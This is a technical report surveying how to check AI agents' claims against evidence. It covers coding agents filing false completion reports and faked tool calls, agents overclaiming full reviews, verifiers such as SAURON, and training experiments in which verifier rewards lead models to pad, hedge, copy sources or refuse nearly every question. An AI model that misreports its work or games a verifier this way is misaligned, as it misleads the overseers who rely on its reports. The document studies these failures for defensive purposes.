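About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation mistakes, and the other 30% were hallucinations. A gate should treat these differently. If the orchestrator has only lost a citation, the gate can restore it instead of deleting a sound claim.

The figures probably overstate the orchestrator's role. The method starts with the last agent and stops at the first error it finds, so if a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues tested sentences from each AI-Q agent separately, they found mistakes in 71% of the researcher's sentences and 31% of the orchestrator's. The method's labels are also rough, matching those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

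Because errors can begin before the orchestrator, a gate should not use an agent's notes as its evidence. Suppose the Harlow agent misreads the contract's 60-day notice period as 90 days, writes that in its notes, and copies it into its report. A verifier that compares the report with the notes finds 90 days in both and passes the claim. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, a searcher invented a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator both passed it on accurately. About 15% of AI-Q's errors and 47% of MS-Agent's began before the orchestrator, so a check of the final text against the orchestrator's inputs would have passed them.

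Early errors can also lead to later ones. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) divided research runs into three equal stages and traced which errors depended on earlier ones. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain of others occurred in the first stage. By the time a gate checks the finished report, one misreading may have affected several claims.

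The gate therefore needs the original pages, which the system must save during the run. The writing agent may benefit from them too. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator excerpts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions, with no clear loss in report quality. The standard error of each figure is about four points, so the gain is uncertain. But the excerpts had a mistake rate of 3.8%, much lower than that of the notes.

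### What agents say they did

Coding agents usually leave detailed logs of their commands and results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked such logs against 435 reports that agents wrote in real sessions. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the logs or went beyond what they showed.

Some false claims describe work that never happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. A verifier can catch this by checking whether the agent ran a test command.

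Agents often do real work but overstate the result. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them, and 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. In another, the agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy status belonged to the old version. A verifier that looks only for a matching action would accept both reports, because the log contains a successful upload in one case and a passing health check in the other. The verifier also has to check which repository or version the action concerned.

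Claims of completion may need the closest checking. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building other agents and compared their final reports with the records. All nine unsupported reports were claims of completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

### Checking the claims against the trace

Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build FaithDetector, a tool that extracts the claims from a finished report and compares each one with the trace. Its instructions cover the kinds of error they had found in earlier reports. They tested it on 2,356 claims that the records could settle. The published percentages imply these counts:

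| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims | 421 | 63 | 484 |
| Faithful claims | 42 | 1,830 | 1,872 |

A gate that blocked every flagged claim would have a block precision of 91%, a false-block rate of 2.2% and a miss rate of 13%. Telling the model what to look for helped considerably. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims in the report, it missed 40% of them and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the faithful ones.

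A fifth of the claims in this test were unfaithful. If only 5% were, the same error rates would lower block precision to 67%. A working gate would also have to handle claims that the records can't settle, which the test left out.

In one false alarm, an agent reported that the command `npm install`, which installs software packages, had created the file `package-lock.json`. According to the trace, the file was absent beforehand and the command succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not confirmed that the file was there. A gate could avoid this false block by checking whether the file exists.

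### When the report leaves something out

Checking each claim in a report can't reveal a gap that the report doesn't mention. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often such omissions occur. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and used the tool calls to determine which files each agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

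In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In those incomplete runs, it falsely claimed a complete review 53% of the time, left the gap unmentioned 27% of the time, and disclosed it 20% of the time. The last column below shows the share of misleading reports that a perfect check of explicit claims could catch.

| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim of full review | Gap not mentioned | Misleading reports a claim check could catch |
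|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 61% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 13% |
| All 12 models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 66% |

The same gate could therefore work well with one model and miss most of the misleading reports from another. Such reports can also hide serious problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates don't apply to all agent work.

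To catch an omission, a verifier has to start from the request and ask whether the agent did each thing the user wanted.

### SAURON and the spending report

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, which grades an agent's finished run against a list of criteria. It uses the agent's response and trace, and the final state of the files and data the agent worked on.

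In their main example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. The run behind that reply has 51 recorded events, and the list has 30 criteria. Three of them show why SAURON needs more than one source:

- The stored savings goal is $20,000. The final state of the user's data settles this.
- The total for Amazon purchases matches the account data. The report says $1,147, but the trace shows that the account data gave $1,832.48, so the criterion fails.
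- The agent looked at the Chase bank account before reporting the total. Only the order of events in the trace can show this.

SAURON's investigator component searches the records and proposes claims as evidence for or against each criterion. Each claim must come with a source locator, which gives the exact location of the evidence. For the savings goal, the locator is `budget.house_fund.goal`. A separate verifier retrieves the content at that location and checks the claim in one of two ways.

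For an exact claim, such as the $20,000 goal, a program compares the claimed value with the stored one. An interpretation, such as the claim that the report attributes the overspending to one-off Amazon purchases, goes to an isolated checker. The checker is a separate language model call that receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. If SAURON can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim. In the example, the source cited for the claim that the agent emailed the report doesn't exist, so SAURON rejects that claim.

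The investigator then proposes a verdict on the criterion, and a final check accepts the verdict only if the verified claims support it. SAURON saves those claims and their locators with the verdict, so a person can look up the evidence. If SAURON runs out of time or budget, it marks the remaining criteria as failed.

### How accurate SAURON is

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent, in which people had judged 2,586 criteria. F1 here measures how well each verifier found the criteria the agent had failed.

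| Verifier | What it reads | F1 | Cost for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Response, final state and trace | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Response and final state | 0.92 | $388 |
| Autorubric | Response only | 0.65 | $76 |

All three used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the large gap between SAURON and Autorubric doesn't come from a better model. A judge that reads only the response has little information to use when the response is a single line.

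In another test, the researchers planted faults in recorded runs, such as a missing tool call or a claim about an action the agent never took. SAURON caught 97% of 637 faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching runs without the fault. Autorubric caught 51% and raised false alarms on 68%. When given the full trace, it caught 84% and raised false alarms on 13%, so access to the evidence explains much, but not all, of SAURON's advantage. If only 5% of runs had a fault, instead of half as in this test, about 72% of the runs SAURON blocked would have a fault.

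The researchers also removed parts of SAURON to see what each contributed. Removing the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, and removing the isolated checker lowered it by 0.03. Sending exact values to that checker instead of comparing them mechanically made no difference. Exact claims were rare in this test, and the language model handled them well. The mechanical comparison still has the practical advantage of giving the same result on every run.

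SAURON's judgements differed from the human judgements on 65 criteria. In 48 of these cases it applied a stricter interpretation of the criterion than the annotators did, and only three of the differences were about what the evidence showed. A gate built on SAURON would therefore depend heavily on how carefully the criteria were worded.

Sanayei and colleagues used SAURON to grade finished runs and did not test it as a live gate. Price and speed are practical obstacles to live use, at about $3 per run and 17 minutes to grade ten runs one after another. The list of criteria is a larger obstacle because people wrote and reviewed it for these tasks. A live gate would need a new list for each request, and it would not check any requirement missing from that list.

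### A live check on completion

A live check is easier when the task has a result that a program can observe. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) tests a gate that accepts an agent's completion report only after confirming that the promised result exists. Each task has a contract that states the target, the condition to meet and the deadline. If the result is missing, the gate can call the agent again, for up to three rounds and 120 seconds. After that, the task ends as unverified. In one set of trials without the gate, agents made 21 false completion reports.

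This gate doesn't need to interpret the agent's wording, because the contract already defines completion. It suits a request to start a service or save a file. It would not help with a request for a thorough review of a legal contract unless someone first defined what the review must cover.

### What a trace can't settle

A trace records what a tool returned, even if the tool was wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. If the ledger tool had returned the wrong quarterly total for Harlow, the agent's claim would match the trace and pass. The gate would have to query the ledger a different way to find the error.

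The agent must also not be able to write or edit the log, so the system that runs the tools should write it. In a security incident that Smyth and colleagues mention, at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

People outside the organisation often can't make these checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. It found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. Someone who receives a report from one of the other systems has to rely on whoever ran the system.

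### Agents that operate screens

Some agents use websites by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Their traces consist largely of screenshots, which show what the agent could have known when it answered. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) used such traces to score answers to 220 requests in English and Korean. For each request, people listed the information an agent would have to see to justify an answer. For example, if the request was for compact furniture for occasional guests, the agent might have to see that an item can serve as a bed and will fit in a small room.

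An answer passes the support rule only if it completes the task and the screenshots both contain all the required information and support the answer's main claims. Claims based on the model's prior knowledge don't count as supported, even if they are correct. In one example, an agent recommended a Coursera data course as suitable for beginners without leaving the site's landing page. The recommendation might be good, but the agent had not looked at the course.

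The table combines the English and Korean results for three commercial agents. The counts come from the published percentages.

| Agent | Appeared to complete the task | Required evidence never seen | Claims went beyond the evidence | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 183 (83%) | 28 | 48 | 107 (49%) |
| Claude | 167 (76%) | 64 | 33 | 70 (32%) |
| GPT | 134 (61%) | 25 | 32 | 77 (35%) |

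Of the answers that appeared to complete the task, 42% of Gemini's, 58% of Claude's and 43% of GPT's failed the support rule. A gate enforcing this rule would block all of them, including any that were true. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may undervalue answers that combine what the agent saw with reasonable common sense.

A language model made these judgements from a text description of the screenshots, and its judgements matched human labels on 91% of 126 runs. Most disagreements were about whether the agent had seen the required evidence or whether that evidence supported its claims, especially in tasks that depended on visual cues. The errors sometimes came from the description, which in one case left out the relevant details of a product photo that supported the answer. A gate with this fault would block a sound claim that the screen supported. In a separate check, three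 people reviewed 27 Gemini runs in which the judge had found required evidence missing, and all three agreed with it in 25 of them.

Before an answer goes out, a gate could send the agent back to look for required information it never saw, or to narrow a claim that goes beyond what it saw. Looking for evidence need not make the work much longer. On the Korean tasks, Gemini's fully supported answers took an average of 15.9 steps, compared with 18.9 for all its answers that appeared to complete the task, although the supported answers may have come from easier requests.

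## Training experiments on omission, hedging and padding

A gate that only filters finished text doesn't change the model that wrote it. The Harlow agent would make the same kinds of mistake next month, however many claims the gate deleted this month. The model's behaviour can change only if the verdicts reach it, which can happen in three ways:

- As a reward. The model writes several answers to a question, the verifier scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.
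- As a filter on training data. A developer keeps the answers that score best and trains the model to imitate them. A firm could do this without intending to, by fine-tuning its agent on reports that passed the gate.
- As reasons to revise. The gate returns the failed claims and the model rewrites its answer. This affects the answer but not the model's weights.

In each case the model can raise its score by getting more claims right, but also by leaving out risky claims, hedging them, or adding filler claims that are true but don't help answer the question. Revision alone has already produced some hedging. In the cardiology study, for example, it made some sound claims more cautious.

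### Scoring ten claims

Suppose the next Harlow report makes ten claims and the evidence supports eight. If S is the number of supported claims and T the total, the simplest reward is S/T. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses S/(1 + T), which avoids division by zero when an answer has no claims. The paper also tests a bonus for detail, λ log(1 + S), where λ sets the bonus's weight. The last column below adds this bonus with λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms.

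| What the model does | S | T | S/T | S/(1 + T) | With detail bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submits the original report | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Deletes the two unsupported claims | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Keeps only one safe claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Adds ten true but irrelevant claims | 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| Deletes the two and adds the ten | 18 | 18 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.24 |

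Under S/T, the share of claims that are supported, a report with one safe claim scores as well as a properly corrected one. Dividing by 1 + T instead lowers the short report's score, but the agent can still raise its own score from 0.73 to 0.86 by adding ten facts about the contract's layout and leaving both errors in place. With the detail bonus, this padded report outscores the corrected one.

The second reward also discourages claims that are probably right. Adding a claim raises the expected value of S/(1 + T) only if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds the current value, which is 0.89 for the corrected report. A claim with an 80% chance of being supported would lower the expected score, so training would favour leaving it out, although the reader might want it with a suitable caveat.

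### Higher precision, less useful answers

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with different combinations of rewards. They verified answers with a faster version of VERISCORE that took less than five seconds per answer instead of two minutes. To reward relevance, they had a language model compare each answer with one from a reference model and give a bonus if the new answer was better.

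The table shows average results over six sets of factual questions. The last column shows how often another judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
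| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the model was rewarded only for precision, it made more supported claims, but the judge preferred its answers less often. Adding the detail bonus produced the highest precision and the least preferred answers, because the model added true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details of his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

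The relevance bonus largely stopped the padding but lowered precision by 1.6 points. When Chen and colleagues gave detail ten times as much weight, the padding returned despite the bonus. The setting with the highest precision and the one with the most supported claims both lost to the untrained model in the judge's comparisons, so a designer who monitored only those two measures would have missed the problem.

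Selecting training data for precision had a different side effect, the omission of supported claims. For each question, the researchers kept the most precise of ten answers and trained the model to imitate it. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They then trained the model on pairs of answers that differed in precision but were within about 10% of each other in length. Precision reached 67.8% and the number of supported claims recovered to 25.7. Matching the lengths therefore prevented omission, but it did not keep the answers useful, as the judge preferred only 37.8% of them.

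Automatic judges produced all these figures, and no person checked the answers. The final precision scores use the original VERISCORE, which is closely related to the verifier that gave the rewards, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to write claims that VERISCORE rates as supported.

### Five methods on one model

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five training methods for factuality. One is FactGRPO, the method from Chen and colleagues. FLAME and FactAlign train the model on stored answers that a verifier has ranked or labelled. KnowRL and FAITH reward short answers to questions with a known answer, and give credit for some refusals.

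The researchers trained all five on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on the same questions. None substantially improved factuality over the untrained model. The table shows the results for biographies. The last column counts only the supported claims that a language model labelled relevant.

| Method | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
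| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH has the highest precision because it outputs very little text. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. This happened in the first stage of training, when the model imitated very short reference answers, and the later rewards did not reverse it. So a model can learn omission from example answers before it is trained on any verdicts.

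KnowRL kept answering on this common test, but in four runs of its original setup, the model refused 97–100% of questions by the final fifth of training. These runs either skipped the initial imitation stage or used the higher learning rate in the released code. A run with that stage and the lower learning rate refused about 0.2% of questions.

The reward is 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, so refusing earns more whenever p is below two-thirds. In the run that kept answering, the average reward stayed near −0.64, less than refusals would have earned. Longer training might therefore have produced refusals in that run too.

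The released KnowRL checkpoint had learned to refuse questions. On 500 difficult factual questions, refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the metric leaves out refusals.

Filler claims appeared in about two-fifths of the long answers from every method except FAITH. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of such claims, and its relevance bonus contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3. Even so, the training may not have taught the model to pad. Counting only relevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision by 4 points on biographies and 15 on general requests, compared with 7 and 13 for the untrained model. The audit described earlier found that many claims labeled irrelevant were relevant, so the true share of answers with filler may be lower.

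Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once and with little computing power. They ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The results therefore don't settle whether Chen and colleagues' gain of 23 points would appear with full training, but they do show that the gain is not easy to obtain with a fraction of the computing power.

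### Shorter answers and copied sentences

An all-or-nothing reward creates a stronger incentive to omit claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave a model one point if no sentence in its answer was unsupported and nothing otherwise, much like a gate that withholds the whole answer when one claim fails. At the 5% error rate used in the earlier calculation, an answer with 30 claims would earn the point 21% of the time and an answer with five claims 77% of the time, so the model could more than triple its expected reward just by cutting 25 claims.

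The researchers trained two open models this way and scored the answers against a checklist of points each question called for. With Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7 and the checklist score from 0.46 to 0.33. With an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, the share rose from 21% to 51%, but the number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6 and the checklist score from 0.36 to 0.16. So the models had dropped information that users needed as well as unsupported claims. Qwen also got worse at creative writing, where its win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 21% to 11%.

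A model can also pass more checks by copying its sources. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show why this raises the usual reward, the share of supported sentences. Let a be the share of the model's own sentences that are supported, c the share of copied sentences that are supported, and r the share of sentences that are copied. The reward is then

a + r(c − a)

In RAGTruth's human labels, 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves and 1.9% of the sentences they copied were unsupported. At these rates, a reward equal to the share of supported sentences is 0.878 + 0.103r, where r is the share of sentences copied. A model could therefore raise its reward from 0.878 to 0.981 by copying every sentence instead of none.

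Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages, using a MiniCheck model as the verifier. They also tried two common defences, a penalty for moving far from the original model and another for copying. In the table, an "empty" sentence is one that the verifier accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song. The last column shows how many of the expected short answers the text contained.

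| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With penalty for moving away | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

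Training with the support reward alone produced nearly perfect scores and 14-word answers. Each penalty reduced copying but led to more refusals and empty sentences. Penalising shortcuts one at a time is therefore unreliable, because the model can switch to an unpenalised one.

Copying is sometimes appropriate, as when a user wants the notice clause in the Harlow contract quoted exactly. But a model trained to copy would probably omit one of the most useful statements in the report, that Harlow billed 6% more in the third quarter, because that figure is calculated from the ledger and doesn't appear in it.

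### Do checked models hedge more?

Hedging a claim can get it past the verifier. The contract contradicts "Harlow requires 90 days' notice", but "Harlow may require longer notice in some cases" is harder to contradict. A gate that blocks only contradicted claims will usually pass the hedged version. A gate that requires positive support may block even justified hedges, as FinGround often did.

The most direct measurement comes from *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a 32-billion-parameter model to describe images. The training compares the model's captions with reference captions and checks each difference against the image. A model could avoid errors by writing "possibly" or "A or B", so the reward penalizes such phrases beyond a quota that grows with the caption's length. The model used 0.89 vague phrases per 100 words when trained with this penalty and 1.75 when trained without it.

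The additional hedging made almost no difference to accuracy. Captions averaged 1.60 false claims and 0.76 missing facts without the hedging penalty, and 1.52 and 0.80 with it. The model could therefore have hedged less without making more errors. But *ClaimDiff-RL* gives no figure for hedging before reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that a penalty reduces hedging but not whether checking claims increased it. Image captions also differ from reports in which the agent must explain gaps in its evidence.

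In the cardiology rewrites, the model weakened 23% of the sound claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted, compared with 14% of the real errors. The difference is uncertain with so few claims, but it suggests a risk in returning verdicts to a model, which may hedge a correct claim when the verifier wrongly blocks it.

### Warranted caution and evasion

Whether a hedge is cautious or evasive depends on the evidence, so counting words like "may" can't distinguish the two. If the Harlow agent has checked nine of 14 invoices, it should write that the other five may contain overcharges. If it has checked all 14 and found one overcharge, writing "some invoices may contain discrepancies" would hide that finding. The judge in ClaimDiff-RL marks a hedge as an error only if the image supports a definite claim. The separate penalty is cruder because it counts hedging phrases whether or not they are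 justified.

Models can learn when to be cautious if their training examples show them when caution is appropriate. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured how often Llama 2 7B answered each of a set of trivia questions correctly, then fine-tuned copies of the model on trivia questions.

- One copy learned the correct answer to every question. On unfamiliar test questions, it mostly guessed wrong.
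- Another learned to say "I don't know" on the unfamiliar training questions. It did the same on unfamiliar test questions and still answered familiar ones.
- The third saw "I don't know" just as often, but on randomly chosen questions. Its refusals were no more common on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

The last two copies had the same number of cautious examples, so the difference came from where those examples were placed. This matters for a gate with many false blocks, which could train the model to hedge sound and unsound claims alike. Readers would then learn little from the hedges.

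The reward for abstaining also sets how confident the model must be before attempting an answer is worthwhile. The table shows this threshold for four rewards, calculated without other terms such as KnowRL's bonus for correct formatting.

| Reward scheme | Right | Wrong | Abstains or omits | An attempt earns more if its chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, abstaining penalised | +2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
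| Kang and colleagues, abstaining neutral | +2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| KnowRL | +2 | −1 | +1 | 67% |
| Liu and Wang (described below), per claim | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 60% |

Kang and colleagues' model guessed on unfamiliar questions with the first reward and abstained with the second, though the two differed only in the reward for "I don't know". KnowRL's rule is only slightly stricter than the second, but most of its runs ended with the model refusing almost every question. The break-even point shows which behaviour the reward favours on average, but not whether training will teach the model to tell which questions it can answer or to refuse everything.

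Some evidence also suggests that expressions of doubt can match real uncertainty. *It's All Training* (2026) tested models trained on synthetic reasoning that marks individual claims as confident or uncertain. In models with at least 350 million parameters, when the reasoning had more uncertain marks than confident ones, the answers had lower factual precision and made fewer claims. In a model with 56 million parameters, the marks did not predict precision. The marks appear in the model's reasoning, so they help a reader only if the answer also expresses the doubt.

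Hedges help readers most when they mark false claims. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed on exactly the statements that were wrong. People's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct statements barely changed. When the system chose where to hedge, acceptance fell by 16 points on the errors it flagged and by 18 points on correct statements. Neither change was statistically significant, and there was no sign that these hedges helped people tell correct statements from incorrect ones.

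### Rewards for relevance, coverage and confidence

The relevance bonus is the simplest remedy, and it reversed the fall in preference in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But it compares whole answers, so it doesn't identify which information is missing, and an answer could win the comparison even if it omitted a date the user needed.

A checklist can reward that missing information directly. Wang and colleagues had two language models list the required and optional points for each question, then trained models on different mixtures of support and coverage. For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

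| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 |

The combined reward improved both support and coverage, but it kept less than half of the gain in support. The DeepSeek model kept more of it, with 38% of answers fully supported and a checklist score of 0.46. Rewarding coverage alone more than doubled the number of claims in Qwen's answers and halved the share that were fully supported. A checklist therefore complements a verifier but can't replace it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same pairing but prepares its checklists in advance, which avoids web searches during training. Checklists can also encourage padding. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided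 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that exploit vague completeness criteria by writing long answers with little substance.

Pham and colleagues changed the scoring so that a sentence earns credit only if the model wrote most of it itself, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. Their method also scores each sentence separately. Ordinary training gives every sentence the score of the whole answer, so it rewards copied or empty sentences that appear beside good ones.

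They tested this on four models and five sets of questions. The median drop in the error rate of the models' own sentences was 38%, and the median rise in the number of supported sentences they wrote was 46%. People who checked one model's answers found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. Two automatic judges rated the answers about equal to the untrained models' answers, and scored the other training methods lower. This is the strongest evidence here that a reward based on a verifier can reduce errors without making the model say less.

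But the models get no reward for declining to answer. Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2%, and the models refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer. In those cases, a judge preferred the untrained model's refusal, so the method removes some warranted caution along with the evasion.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to attach a confidence score to each claim. They found that a single reward for accuracy and calibration pushed the model towards high confidence in everything, so they trained the two separately. First, another language model corrects the confidence scores to match VERISCORE's verdicts, and the model being trained learns to prefer the corrected version. They then reward the model for correct claims, excluding the text that expresses confidence from this training. In use, claims below a chosen confidence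 score are dropped, and the rest appear with their scores.

Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on general factual questions and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Liu and Wang also report large gains over Chen and colleagues' method, but that comparison is doubtful because the two groups seem to have measured accuracy differently. Liu and Wang's scores for that method are identical to the ones Chen and colleagues published, yet the untrained baseline for biographies is 45.7% in Liu and Wang's paper and 25.9% in Chen and colleagues' paper.

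The confidence scores improved less than the accuracy. On FactBench, a set of questions from real users, a correct claim received a higher score than an incorrect one about 67% of the time, up from 54% before training. On biographies, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 0.12 to 0.19. The training labels may be partly responsible, because only 65% of VERISCORE's rejections were correct in the audit described earlier. A model trained on those labels will sometimes learn to doubt correct claims.

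### Checking for these effects in use

These experiments train open models to answer questions or describe images, usually for a few hundred or a few thousand steps. None measures how a deployed gate affects a frontier agent. A stronger model might need fewer shortcuts because it gets more claims right, or it might find shortcuts that the small models missed, and these experiments can't show which is more likely.

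A firm that returns verdicts to its agent can look for these effects by running the same set of requests before and after each update. It should compare how many claims the agent makes, what share of the required points it covers, how often it refuses when the files contain the answer, and how often it hedges when the evidence is clear. For the Harlow review, the required points would include the notice period, the quarterly totals and the number of invoices checked. If the gate blocks fewer claims after an update and the quarterly totals have disappeared from the reports, the agent has probably learned to leave them out.

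## Deployed products and reported failures

Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google sell services that check a model's text against material the customer supplies, and OpenAI publishes a software library with a similar check. The descriptions below are based on the providers' documentation as of 2026.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service that marks the passages a source doesn't support and can also rewrite them. AWS has two products. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes the first, which scores a whole response for agreement with a source and relevance to the user's question. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the second, Automated Reasoning checks, which turns a document of rules into formal logic (a "policy") and tests whether a response is consistent with it. Google Cloud's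 *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that scores a text and cites supporting passages for each sentence. OpenAI's check searches the customer's stored documents for evidence supporting the claims in a response.

| Product | Unit checked | Evidence | Threshold | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft groundedness detection | The text, with unsupported passages marked | Supplied documents | No setting | Flags the passages, or rewrites them if the customer turns on correction |
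| AWS grounding check | The whole response | Supplied source | Customer chooses, from 0 to 0.99 | Blocks the response, or only reports the result |
| AWS Automated Reasoning checks | Claims that the policy's variables can express | Rules from a supplied document | Customer chooses a confidence level | Reports a finding, never blocks |
| Google check grounding | The sentence | Up to 200 supplied passages | Customer chooses, 0.6 by default | Returns a low score and no citation |
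| OpenAI hallucination check | Claims in the response | Customer's stored documents | Customer chooses a confidence level | Flags the response |

Most of these products check claims, but the customer has to build the rest of the system that blocks unsupported ones. None simply deletes an unsupported claim and sends the remaining text to the reader.

### Whole answers, sentences and rules

The AWS grounding check gives each answer a single score, so no threshold can separate the supported claims in an answer from the unsupported ones. Suppose the firm runs the original Harlow answer, with seven supported claims and three unsupported ones, through the check with a threshold of 0.7. If the answer scores 0.65, the reader gets a standard message and none of the seven supported claims. If it scores 0.75, the reader gets the whole answer, including the three unsupported claims.

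The relevance score also does little to prevent padding. AWS divides a response into chunks and treats the whole response as relevant if any chunk is. An agent that answers the question in its first paragraph could therefore add a page of filler claims and still pass the relevance check.

Google's service treats each sentence as one claim. In one of its examples, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation because only Winslet appeared in *Titanic*, so a gate that deleted the sentence would also delete the correct claim about Winslet. An extractor such as Claimify could split the sentence before it is checked. Google also returns an overall score, which is roughly the share of claims with support. The Harlow answer would score about 0.7, so a developer who accepted every answer scoring above two-thirds would let all three of its errors through.

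The citations need checking too. In another of Google's examples, the sentence "It was released in 1997" is correct, and one of the two supplied passages gives the release date. But the citation points to the other passage, which mentions only the sinking in 1912 and so doesn't support the claim.

Automated Reasoning checks test only what the policy has a variable for. In an example from AWS, the claim "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" could be marked valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. Gupta's credit-card gate had the same kind of gap when the model left a name out of its declared list.

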